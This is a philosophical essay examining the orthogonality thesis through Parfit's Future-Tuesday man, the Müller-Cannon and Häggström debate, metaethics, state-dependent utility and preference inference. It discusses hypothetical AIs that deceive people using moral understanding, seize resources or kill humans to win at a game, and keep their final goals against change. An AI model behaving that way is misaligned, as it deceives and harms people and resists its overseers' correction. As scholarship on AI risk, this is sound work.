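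The essay argues that intelligence could not work any other way, because values filter which possibilities an agent considers. A chess player with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and ordinary life doesn't even have a fixed list of moves. An agent that first built a neutral picture of the world and then checked every possibility against its goal would never finish. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this the frame problem.

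According to the essay, large language models avoid the problem because they learn human values along with human knowledge from human writing. If someone asked such a model to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, it would not propose human bodies as raw material, because nothing it had learned would make that a plausible next step.

The argument gives a good reason to think that a capable agent needs a filter to ignore most of what it could consider, but it is much less clear that this filter must contain the values of living things. Strong chess programs avoid examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences by learning which positions tend to lead to a win, and this learning serves only the goal of winning. A paperclip maker might similarly learn which facts tend to matter for paperclips. The essay's answer is that the world, unlike chess, is open-ended, and that many partly conflicting values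 make an agent more adaptable than a single goal can. This may well be true of evolved minds, but the essay offers no evidence that a filter learned for one goal must fail.

Its account of language models also limits the conclusions it supports. If the models take their values from the people whose writing they learn from, different writing would have given them different values. They would still acquire knowledge and values together, but the knowledge wouldn't determine the values.

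### Correlation and possibility

Taylor mainly criticizes the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. She takes it to imply that the shortest program for an agent is about as long as the shortest program for its intelligence plus the shortest description of its goal. She objects that some goals can reuse parts of the mind that pursues them. Suppose the intelligence takes a million bits, a goal about paperclips takes 500, and a goal about some mathematical structure would also take 500 on its own. If the agent already uses that structure to think, adding the mathematical goal might take only 50 bits. Some combinations of intelligence and goals would then be simpler than others, and perhaps more likely.

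This counts against the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. It is less clear whether it refutes Yudkowsky's strong form, which says only that a goal brings no *extra* difficulty when combined with intelligence. If the mathematical goal is easier to combine with intelligence, that doesn't make the paperclip goal any harder to combine with it.

Translation might take extra resources, however. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that a paperclip maker would have to keep translating between physics and a human notion of bent wire, and that more efficient rivals might outcompete it. Even a small loss could matter. If translation leaves one of two otherwise equal agents 1% smaller after each round of growth than it would have been, then after 500 rounds it has 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of its rival's resources. The essay concedes that an agent with a crude goal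 might win early and shut out its competitors, and calls this the real crux. It expects the winners to pursue greater intelligence for its own sake. But they may also need to reinterpret what counts as intelligence as they learn more, so they might not escape the extra work altogether.

Even a strong tendency of this sort would be compatible with the weak form of the thesis. Medical training may make most students care more about their patients, but a few doctors have been murderers, and this did not make them less competent. Taylor's arguments are much more relevant to what to expect of an agent whose goals nobody has fixed in advance, particularly one whose beliefs and values developed together in the same network.

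## The view that intelligence includes judging one's own goals

Taylor expects an agent's goals to change as a side effect of learning. Other critics of the orthogonality thesis expect the agent to change its goals more deliberately. They think an agent able to reason about everything could also reason about its own goals, and would give up any that were worthless. For example, they would expect a brilliant paperclip maker to ask why it was making paperclips, find no good answer, and stop.

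People who disagree about this may disagree about what "intelligence" means, whether there are truths about which ends are worth having, or whether an agent that knew those truths would have to care about them. An example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) helps to separate these questions.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a man who cares a great deal about how his future will feel, and cares equally about every part of it, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. Parfit called this "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". When a Tuesday arrives, the man cares about what he feels as much as anyone would. No false belief explains his indifference. He knows that pain on a Tuesday hurts as much as any other pain, that he will be the one to feel it, and that Tuesdays are just part of a calendar people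 invented.

Suppose he needs an operation and can have either ten hours of agony on Tuesday or two hours of mild pain on Wednesday. On Monday he gives the ten hours of agony no weight, so he books the operation for Tuesday. He can foresee that on Tuesday morning he will want to switch to Wednesday. If he is a good planner, he might pay a deposit so large that he won't want to forfeit it, or tell the surgeon to ignore any change of mind.

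Parfit thought the man irrational, because the fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. Bostrom doesn't say whether he agrees, only that the man need not be unintelligent. The man could be an excellent planner even if he lacked some sensitivity to reasons that a fully rational person would have. Having to outwit himself every week might waste effort, but someone who stayed indifferent during Tuesdays too would avoid that problem and have an equally strange preference.

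The example is awkward for the view that intelligence corrects bad goals. Parfit directed it against the theory that rationality is only a matter of having consistent beliefs and desires and acting on them, so he stipulated that the man had made no factual mistake. If Parfit is right, better information and planning would not change the man's preference. Recognizing that the day of the week is no reason to prefer agony could change it, but whether an intelligent agent must recognize this depends partly on what counts as intelligence.

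### What the word covers

In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, Danaher contrasts two ways of using words like "intelligent" and "rational". Philosophers sometimes use them to judge what a person wants as well, so that someone who longed to count every blade of grass in the world would be deficient in some important way. Economists generally do not assess motives, and would consider the grass-counter as rational as anyone else. Bostrom chooses the narrower meaning because he wants to know what different kinds of systems would do, and a system that falls short of some standard of reason may still be very powerful.

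Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, keeps the thin meaning of "intelligence" and uses "wisdom" for the ability to ask whether a goal should be pursued at all. He rejects the "intelligence-completeness thesis", that a sufficiently intelligent system will thereby have wisdom. He argues that putting more effort into achieving a fixed objective does not by itself give a system the authority to question it. His argument that the intelligence-completeness thesis would make the orthogonality thesis false can't persuade anyone who doubts the orthogonality thesis. He also observes that language models have become far more capable in three years but still flatter their users and invent facts. This is some evidence that a system can become more capable without becoming wiser, though it concerns only existing systems. Chang admits that the boundary between capability and wisdom isn't sharp.

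A defender of the orthogonality thesis doesn't have to settle which meaning of "intelligence" is correct. If a philosopher insists that a sand-counter can't be intelligent, the defender can talk about skill at prediction and planning instead. The meaning matters more when an argument uses the word twice, because it could change between uses.

### Two meanings in one argument

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the standard argument for the danger of artificial intelligence does this. They reconstruct it as follows:

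1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity, meaning that it might lead to our extinction.

They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In step 1 it means general intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. In step 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal. An argument that relies on such a change in meaning is invalid. Treating instrumental intelligence as part of general intelligence doesn't fix this, because the orthogonality thesis would then be true only of that part.

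Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, step 2 looks doubtful. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and change it, so an intellect that surpassed ours in nearly every domain should be able to do the same. Someone who denied that it would change its goals would have to say that it couldn't or wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting on the result. But humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

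If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, step 1 looks doubtful. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they can't consider anything beyond the board. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it realises that controlling more electricity would help it play better. To realise this, it has to consider things outside the game. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways of carrying out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They think a machine that could reason as broadly as the general could also consider whether its goals were worth having.

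Müller and Cannon illustrate this with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary, vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. On the usual picture, it can work out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. But it apparently can't work out that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts but not the last two.

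Müller and Cannon's comparison with the general doesn't fully support their view. She gives up the battle for the sake of the war, so her broader thinking still serves a goal she hasn't questioned. She could also ask whether the war is worth winning, but that is a different question, and her skill at choosing battles doesn't guarantee that the answer would motivate her. Müller and Cannon also agree that any goal can go with any level of instrumental intelligence, so their argument leaves Bostrom's thesis intact on his own definition of intelligence. They deny that the thesis holds for agents that can think about anything.

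### Judging a goal by what standard?

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental, so the standard argument needs only one meaning of "intelligence". He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and leaves open how often it would. But it would need a criterion to judge whether another goal was better. A paperclip maker that wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead would, like Yudkowsky's, judge each goal by the number of paperclips that would result, so it would normally keep its goal.

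Parfit's man would reason in a similar way. Suppose a pill would make him care about future Tuesdays as much as other days, and he expects ten more choices like the one about the operation. Without the pill, if he sticks to his plans, he will have a hundred hours of agony, all on Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about in advance. With the pill, he would choose Wednesday each time and have twenty hours of mild pain, which he does care about. So he refuses the pill. He would refuse it even during the agony of a Tuesday, because it would not help him that day and he still wouldn't care about later Tuesdays.

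Häggström allows for exceptions in which a machine would change its goal. In his example, a more powerful AI orders the paperclip maker to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The machine would change its goal for the sake of paperclips, without learning that they were worthless.

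The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that, by some more fundamental measure, preserving ecosystems was the better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. It would have wanted to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that making paperclips can be a stable final goal. The answer would also explain away any counterexample, because whenever someone gave up a final goal after reflection, a defender could say that the goal had always been conditional.

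He has a better answer to the puzzle about AlphaGo+++. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent machine can consider any claim that humans can, but it won't conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it is too intelligent to make that mistake. Müller and Cannon say the machine is supposed to lack certain thoughts, such as that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means the number of Go games the machine wins, that claim is false, so the machine is right not to accept it. If the claim means that killing all humans would violate more of the Ten Commandments, the machine can see that it is true and still not care.

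Müller and Cannon could say they meant instead that killing all humans would be bad whatever anyone wanted. Häggström agrees that this could change the result. The machine would give up its goal if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled an agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out, so he treats the possibility as a reason to lower the estimated risk from AI, though not to zero.

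Assuming that counting sand is worthless if any end is, these are the possibilities for a brilliant agent that counts sand.

| Are there truths about which ends are worth having? | Would the agent learn them? | Would knowing them make it change its goal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | There is nothing to discover, and it keeps counting |
| Yes | No | – | It keeps counting and doesn't know that this is pointless |
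| Yes | Yes | No | It keeps counting and knows that this is pointless |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It stops |

### Whether there are truths about ends

Moral realists believe that there are truths about what is good that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Some of them think the last row is the likely one for an agent far more intelligent than any human. A machine able to take over the world would have to know a great deal of mathematics, and would know that there can't be a married bachelor. Nobody discovers such truths by observation. These realists argue that a mind able to grasp them should also be able to grasp that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. Imagining a brilliant machine that never notices this doesn't persuade them otherwise, because one can also imagine a brilliant machine that rejects the theory of evolution, but would expect a real one to accept it.

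The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related complaint about the usual story of the paperclip maker. In that story, the machine understands human moral philosophy better than any human, because this helps it deceive people, yet it never uses that understanding to question its own purpose. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but says it is not trivial.

The comparison with mathematics has a weakness. A machine that makes mistakes in calculus will build factories that fail, so its own goal gives it a reason to correct them. But if it is wrong about whether paperclips are worth making, it won't make fewer paperclips as a result. Nor would it be contradicting itself, as it would by believing in married bachelors. Realists can reply that an able mind follows arguments wherever they lead, whether or not this serves its goals. Humans sometimes do, but that doesn't show that every mind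 able to plan well must.

The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that there are such truths to find. As Davies (2015) explains, she calls people "realists" if they think that some evaluative facts "hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes". Most realists accept that evolution helped shape those attitudes, and Street argues that this is a problem for them. If evolution had no connection with the evaluative truths, our attitudes match them only by luck. If realists say that evolution favoured people who could perceive the truths, a simpler explanation is that certain attitudes helped our ancestors leave descendants. Our confidence that Parfit's man is irrational might then reflect only our evolutionary history.

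Street defended such people in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), whose subtitle calls them "ideally coherent eccentrics". According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critic's reply, she distinguishes two ways of imagining the man. In one, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. Our discomfort may then be partly about whether it is wrong to impose suffering on someone against his will.

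The other man doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he is feeling it. Street calls him Indy, and supposes that some bizarre evolutionary history has made him detached from pain during regular periods that happen to coincide with Tuesdays. He is like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. Street argues that Indy is not so obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail, because on Tuesdays he doesn't suffer from pain in the ordinary way.

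The critic answers that Indy differs from the pure case we usually have in mind, a man whose experiences are the same all week and who discounts pain only because it falls on a Tuesday. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could tell that it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him, so his preference may be about how much he suffers and not about the day. The critic proposes offering Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that controls his experience. The Tuesday session would make him suffer intensely, if necessary by convincing him that it was Wednesday, and the Wednesday session would make him suffer moderately. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

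This is a good objection to using Indy as a defence of Parfit's man. But the critic has only an intuition that choosing the Tuesday session is irrational, and a follower of Street will ask why that intuition should have authority. The man has not contradicted himself or miscalculated. Parfit and Street could agree about everything he believes, how well he plans and what he will do next, and still disagree about whether he is making a mistake.

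People who reject realism can still argue about which goals are good. Müller and Cannon suggest that people who think any goal is as good as any other couldn't even discuss with an opponent whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström, who is sceptical of realism, calls this a straw man and says that he debates ethical positions almost every day. But such debates usually appeal to something the other person already cares about, so they might not persuade an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

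### Whether an agent that knew would have to care

If there are truths about which ends are worth having, an agent might know them and be unmoved. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that critics such as Müller and Cannon misread the orthogonality thesis, which is about how intelligence relates to final goals, not to moral reasoning. A superintelligent machine might be better than anyone at answering questions about what it ought to do, without wanting to do it. Being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give it a motive to change the goal. Similarly, Parfit's man could spend Monday writing a superb defence of Parfit's verdict and still book his operation for Tuesday.

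Humans revise their final goals, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligent machine might not. He suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This doesn't fit people very well, since hunger strikers have starved to death for causes, and causes are goals that people adopt and abandon after reflection. He also suggests, more convincingly, that humans and machines are very different, and that a process independent of a machine's reasoning may determine its goals.

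An exchange in the comments on *Superintelligence 9*, a 2014 post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, shows why human cases are hard to interpret. One commenter imagined a man with a severe intellectual disability who wanted almost nothing but food, sleep, sex and freedom from pain, and doubted that he would still want only those things if magic turned him into a genius. Another replied that the man must have had other goals all along but been unable to start pursuing them. If so, greater intelligence would have revealed those goals rather than created them. A machine built to count sand might have no hidden goals to reveal.

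Other critics think that moral and intellectual abilities develop together. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to ethically relevant facts may depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung answers that moral ability is different from moral motivation. But if responding properly to someone's pain includes being moved by it, Railton's suggestion is also about motivation, and Dung's distinction doesn't answer it. Dung says his opponents would have to show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He considers it an open question whether engineers could train the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence using almost any reward.

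Another philosophical argument that knowing leads to caring relies on strong moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements always motivate. If internalism and moral realism are both true, and a superintelligence would discover the moral truths, it seems they would have to motivate it. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics, which studies the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

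He argues that even strong internalism would not guarantee good behaviour. Philosophers have long discussed amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but feel no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such people exist, but say that when an amoralist declares killing to be wrong, he isn't making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because he lacks some of the concepts. A machine might likewise declare that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalists would say that its declaration was not a sincere moral judgement, but this would not prevent the killing.

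Strong internalism, like any view on which some beliefs must bring desires with them, would refute free recombination. But it threatens the orthogonality thesis only if a machine that couldn't make such judgements would plan worse. A critic could object that such a machine would be deficient in ethics, a domain of interest, and so would not be superintelligent in the general sense. However, the definition requires superiority only in *virtually* all domains, and a machine that surpassed humans in every domain except ethics would be no easier to control.

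## Whether behaviour settles which beliefs and goals an agent has

A machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips may believe this and not care, or it may not really believe it. It would act the same way in either case. Free recombination assumes that each agent has one set of beliefs and one final goal. Realists think something inside the agent settles what these are, while interpretationists think the best interpretation of the agent does, and several interpretations may be equally good. So it matters how many combinations of beliefs and goals fit everything an agent would do.

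### Two walkers who always choose alike

The walker deciding whether to take her umbrella gave rain a probability of 0.5, and her expected utility was 6 with the umbrella and 5 without it. Suppose a new walker gives rain a probability of 0.8. She values each rainy outcome at 0.625 times the first walker's value, and each dry outcome at 2.5 times.

| | Rain (0.8) | Dry (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
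| Take the umbrella | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Go without | 0 | 25 | 5 |

The expected utilities are still 6 and 5, so she takes the umbrella too. Baccelli (2019) sets out the general rule for the multipliers in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. The multiplier for the values in each state of the world is the state's old probability divided by its new one, which here gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The change in value cancels the change in probability, so every option keeps its expected utility. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), the new probability can be anything strictly between 0 and 1.

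A forecast would not help an observer tell the two walkers apart. Suppose both walkers hear a warning that is twice as likely if rain is coming as if it is not, and update by Bayes' rule. The first walker's probability of rain rises to 2/3 and the second's to 8/9. For each of them, taking the umbrella is now worth exactly twice as much as going without. As long as they agree on how likely each new piece of evidence would be in wet and dry weather, they will keep making the same choices, even though the second walker's odds on rain will always be four times the first's.

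### Values that depend on the weather

An observer might offer them two bets, one paying £10 if it rains and the other paying £10 if it stays dry. Suppose £10 is worth 1 to the first walker whatever the weather. She is then indifferent between the bets. The second walker is also indifferent, even though she thinks rain is four times as likely as dry weather, because the rule applies to money as well. To her, £10 is worth 0.625 if it rains and 2.5 if it stays dry, so the bets are worth 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5.

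Her values are "state-dependent", meaning that the same prize is worth more to her in one state of the world than in another. The American statistician Leonard Savage (1917–1971) excluded such values by assumption. In his theory, a person whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if she were maximising expected utility, and only one set of probabilities fits her choices. But Baccelli points out that the probabilities are unique only if her values are state-independent, which the axioms do not guarantee. The second walker satisfies every axiom that the first does, because the axioms concern choices and the two walkers make the same ones. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls state-independence a convention.

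People's values often depend on the state of the world. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) considers a woman whose husband may or may not recover. Money might mean much less to her if he died, so the bets she would accept don't reveal how likely she thinks he is to recover. Savage acknowledged the difficulty in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, writing that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until something better came along. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Aumann and Jacques Drèze both noted that Savage's probabilities would not be unique without the assumption that values don't depend on the state.

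It can even be unclear which values are constant. In an example from Baccelli, a crown will be worth one mark if a treaty goes through and half a mark if it fails. A woman is indifferent between winning 100 crowns if it goes through and 100 crowns if it fails. If a crown is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks the treaty has a probability of 1/2 of going through. But 100 crowns would be worth 100 marks if it goes through and 50 marks if it fails, so she is also indifferent between those amounts in marks. If a mark is worth the same to her in both cases, and she values money in proportion to the amount, her probability is 1/3.

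### Ways to recover beliefs from choices

The obvious remedy is to ask her how likely she thinks the treaty is. Economists who want to base beliefs on choices alone do not allow this, because people can say anything. Baccelli argued in earlier work that any complete solution requires preferences that extend beyond choices. For example, the first walker may have no preference between finding £10 on a wet day and on a dry one, while the second would much rather find it on a dry day. Neither can choose the weather, but these preferences would distinguish them.

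Choices alone can reveal beliefs if the agent can influence the event. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks that a burglary has a probability of 0.5 if she leaves the lights off and 0.2 if she leaves them on. An observer who wants to rewrite her beliefs must multiply her values by some number *a* if there is a burglary and *b* if there is not, and divide her probabilities by the same numbers. Each new pair of probabilities has to add up to 1:

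0.5/*a* + 0.5/*b* = 1

0.2/*a* + 0.8/*b* = 1

The only solution is *a* = *b* = 1, which changes nothing. Drèze concluded that an observer can separate beliefs from state-dependent values only when the agent has this kind of influence. Baccelli disagrees, because some agents without influence also evaluate different acts with different probabilities. For example, a cautious person may have a range of probabilities for rain and judge each act by the least favourable one. Her choices can reveal the whole range, but an observer may find it hard to tell how much of the range comes from uncertainty about the weather and how much from caution.

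Baccelli grants that this is only a partial solution. He has to assume that if an agent's values depend on the state, they do so in the same way for every act. His argument also does not help with an agent that maximises expected utility with fixed probabilities, like the machines in many discussions of the orthogonality thesis.

### What the trade-off cannot change

Taylor uses a version of this trade-off in her case for the obliqueness thesis. She takes any claim about the world, doubles the weight of the possibilities in which it is true, halves the values there, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The agent's choices stay the same. Taylor writes the new value as a function of the outcome alone, but her formula also depends on whether the claim is true. If the same outcome can occur whether or not the claim is true, that outcome needs two values, so she too needs state-dependent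 values.

Taylor reasons that beliefs are unlikely to be independent of intelligence, so if values can stand in for beliefs, values are unlikely to be independent of it either. The example of the two walkers shows a weakness in this argument. As the walkers learn about the weather, their probabilities change, but their values don't have to. Their values trade off against their starting probabilities, which Bayes' rule doesn't require them to revise. Taylor expects a reply of this sort, but doubts that real beliefs divide so neatly into starting probabilities and updates on evidence.

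The trade-off also leaves much of what an agent wants unchanged. Because the multipliers are positive, they cannot reverse an agent's preference between two options in the same state. Both walkers prefer having the umbrella in the rain and not carrying it in the sun. No probability of rain could make their choices fit the desires of a woman who most likes being out in the rain without an umbrella.

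### Reversing the goal and the reasoning

All of this assumes that the agent chooses well by its own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a goal together with a "planner", which turns any goal into a way of behaving, and may do so badly. They also suppose that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so watching it for longer could teach the observer nothing. The first walker's behaviour then fits at least these descriptions:

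| Description | Expected utility of taking the umbrella | Expected utility of going without | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with her original goal | 6 | 5 | The highest |
| Anti-rational, with the opposite goal | −6 | −5 | The lowest |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | Takes it whenever the probability of rain is above 3/7 |

All three take the umbrella, and they would agree at every probability of rain except 3/7, where the rational and anti-rational walkers have no preference. Or the walker might want only to do exactly what she does in each situation. She would then be perfectly rational and always get what she wanted.

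Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any behaviour and any goal, some planner leads from that goal to that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its goal and produce the same behaviour regardless. Their main result is that we cannot identify the right description by choosing the simplest one that fits the behaviour, as scientists might do with theories that fit the same data.

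They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. A few extra instructions in the program for the rational walker reverse both her goal and her way of choosing, so the rational and anti-rational descriptions are about equally simple. The description with no goal is nearly as simple as the simplest one that fits, because any description that fits can be run to produce the behaviour, and a short program can turn the behaviour into the description with no goal. If the simplest description takes a million bits and the conversion takes 100, the description with no goal takes at most 1,000,100 bits. These comparisons hold only in programming languages that can express such operations briefly, since someone could design a language in which any chosen description was one character long.

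Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description people would find reasonable is much longer than these. That description would have to specify how far each bias distorts each choice, so as to separate what someone wants from her mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently.

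This part of the case is weaker, because the reasonable description can be complicated without a simpler one existing. If a woman's brain produces her behaviour by working out how to get what she wants, the shortest program for her behaviour might do the same. The description with no goal would then be built on top of the reasonable one and be slightly longer. The reversed description would still be a problem. If the reversal takes two extra bits, and each bit halves a description's weight, the reversed description still gets a fifth of the two descriptions' combined weight. People who only want to predict what she does can ignore this, because both descriptions predict the same acts, but a friend who wants to give her what she wants cannot.

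Yet people regularly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. Interpretationists use the principle of charity for the same purpose.

The result matters less for the orthogonality thesis than it does for human beings. An agent that always did what was worst for its goal might predict very well, but nobody would call it good at means-end reasoning. Calling an agent highly intelligent therefore rules out the anti-rational description and the one with no goal. Ruling out the description on which the agent wants only to do what it does requires a further presumption about which goals are likely.

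### When the observer knows more

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several goals can fit even unlimited data equally well. They work out what ambiguity remains with different kinds of data, such as expert demonstrations or comparisons between sequences of events, and whether it matters for a given use. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling the value an agent gives every outcome does not change its choices.

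*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates Armstrong and Mindermann's result as the claim that a goal and a planner together contain strictly more information than the behaviour does. The paper assumes that someone who knew a person's behaviour and the exact form of her irrationality could deduce her goal. That would work for many planners, but not for one that ignores its goal, since every goal would then lead to the same behaviour.

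*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal, that the agent pursues this goal as well as its beliefs allow, and that the agent is right about the effects of its acts in the setting where the observer watches it. In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. The first works for two patients in five and the second for three in five. Its developers then consider using the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

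Two models of the disease fit all the observations. On one, the first treatment would work for one in five of these new patients and the second for four in five. On the other, the first would work for four in five and the second for two in five. Nobody can tell from the system's record which model it relies on, and therefore which treatment it would choose. The record does narrow the system's estimate of the second treatment's advantage to between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1.

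Here the observer could find out by giving the system some of the new patients and watching what it chooses, because the two models would make it choose differently. But the two walkers would choose alike in every setting, so no experiment on their choices would tell them apart.

### What follows for free recombination

None of this makes any combination of beliefs and goals impossible, because behaviour that fits two combinations rules out neither. An opponent of free recombination has to find a combination that no agent could have, and showing that many combinations fit the same behaviour doesn't do that.

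A defender of free recombination also cannot use Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as a proof. Any goal fits any behaviour if we assume the agent plans badly enough. If an agent had every goal that fits its behaviour, a man asleep in a chair would want paperclips but plan very badly for getting them, and he would have every other goal too. Free recombination would then be true, but we would learn nothing about him from hearing his goals. Something besides fit has to determine which description of an agent's beliefs and goals is correct, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

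Suppose engineers build one machine that behaves like the first walker and stores the probability 0.5 and her four values, and another that stores 0.8 and the second walker's values. Someone who understood the programs could tell them apart, and a realist would say they combine different beliefs with different goals. A third machine stores only the products of probability and value, which are 4 and 2 for taking the umbrella and 0 and 5 for going without. When evidence arrives, it multiplies each product by how likely that evidence would be in the corresponding weather. It always chooses as the other two do, since both walkers' figures give these products. But nothing in it settles whether it believes the probability of rain is 0.5 or 0.8.

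If every agent were like the third machine, the walkers' two combinations of beliefs and goals would be two descriptions of the same agent. Free recombination would mean only that some agent fits each description, and a list of all the combinations would count the same agents many times. A footnote in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a similar possibility about existing AI systems. Many attributions of beliefs might predict a system equally well, and there may be no "ground truth" about which is correct, though the paper denies that this makes beliefs meaningless. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) reports, but does not accept, a more radical view in decision theory, that people should not speak of actual beliefs at all because only preferences are observable.

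The third machine still has a definite preference for having the umbrella if it rains, whatever probability an observer assigns to rain. If a sand-counter worked in the same way, it might be indeterminate how much more it values a counted grain in one possible world than in another. But it would still prefer a higher count in each world, and no trade-off between probabilities and values could reverse that preference. The orthogonality thesis needs only one suitable set of beliefs for each goal, so it is barely weakened if the sand-counter's exact beliefs are indeterminate.

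## Which goals a highly intelligent agent could not keep

An agent that wants to count grains of sand can keep that goal however intelligent it becomes, even if its behaviour doesn't settle exactly what it believes. Some other goals are less durable. Bostrom allows for this by claiming only that intelligence can be combined with "more or less any" final goal, and Armstrong writes more bluntly that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent may be unable to hold such a goal at all, or it may hold the goal for a while and then lose either the goal or its intelligence.

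### Goals too large to hold

An agent has to store its goal and consult it when it makes plans. Suppose an agent wants a panel of 300 switches to be in one of the "good" arrangements. If the good arrangements are those with most of the switches up, a few words describe the goal. But if they follow no pattern, as if a coin toss had decided whether each arrangement was good, the shortest description is a list of all the results. That list would have 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of particles in the universe, so no physical agent could store the goal.

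Armstrong excludes goals like this one. His examples are a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, and one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time. Nearly all the goals a mathematician could define for the switches have no pattern, because there are vastly more ways to sort the arrangements into good and bad than there are descriptions of a manageable length. So "any final goal", read literally, is wrong about almost every goal. This matters less than it sounds, because an intelligent agent could store any goal that someone could write down in a book.

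Bostrom adds that to have a goal, an agent may need to connect it to its decisions as well as store it, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. For example, a thermostat with a treatise on justice on its memory chip does not want justice. These limits affect simple agents more than intelligent ones, so greater intelligence widens the range of goals an agent can hold.

### Goals that cost an agent its intelligence

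The mind Bostrom describes, which urgently desires to be stupid, could be brilliant when it first has that desire, and it would then know better than a dull mind how to satisfy it. Suppose it could destroy most of its abilities today, but its makers would repair it within a week, or it could first spend ten years making sure that nobody would ever repair it. If it wants as many stupid years as possible, it will stay brilliant for those ten years and then destroy most of its abilities. Armstrong also finds it hard to see how an agent with such a goal could have become intelligent, though a designer might give the goal to an agent that was already intelligent.

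Armstrong also describes an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. This goal is less of a threat to the agent's intelligence, because it could impress them by pretending to be less efficient, and pretending well takes skill.

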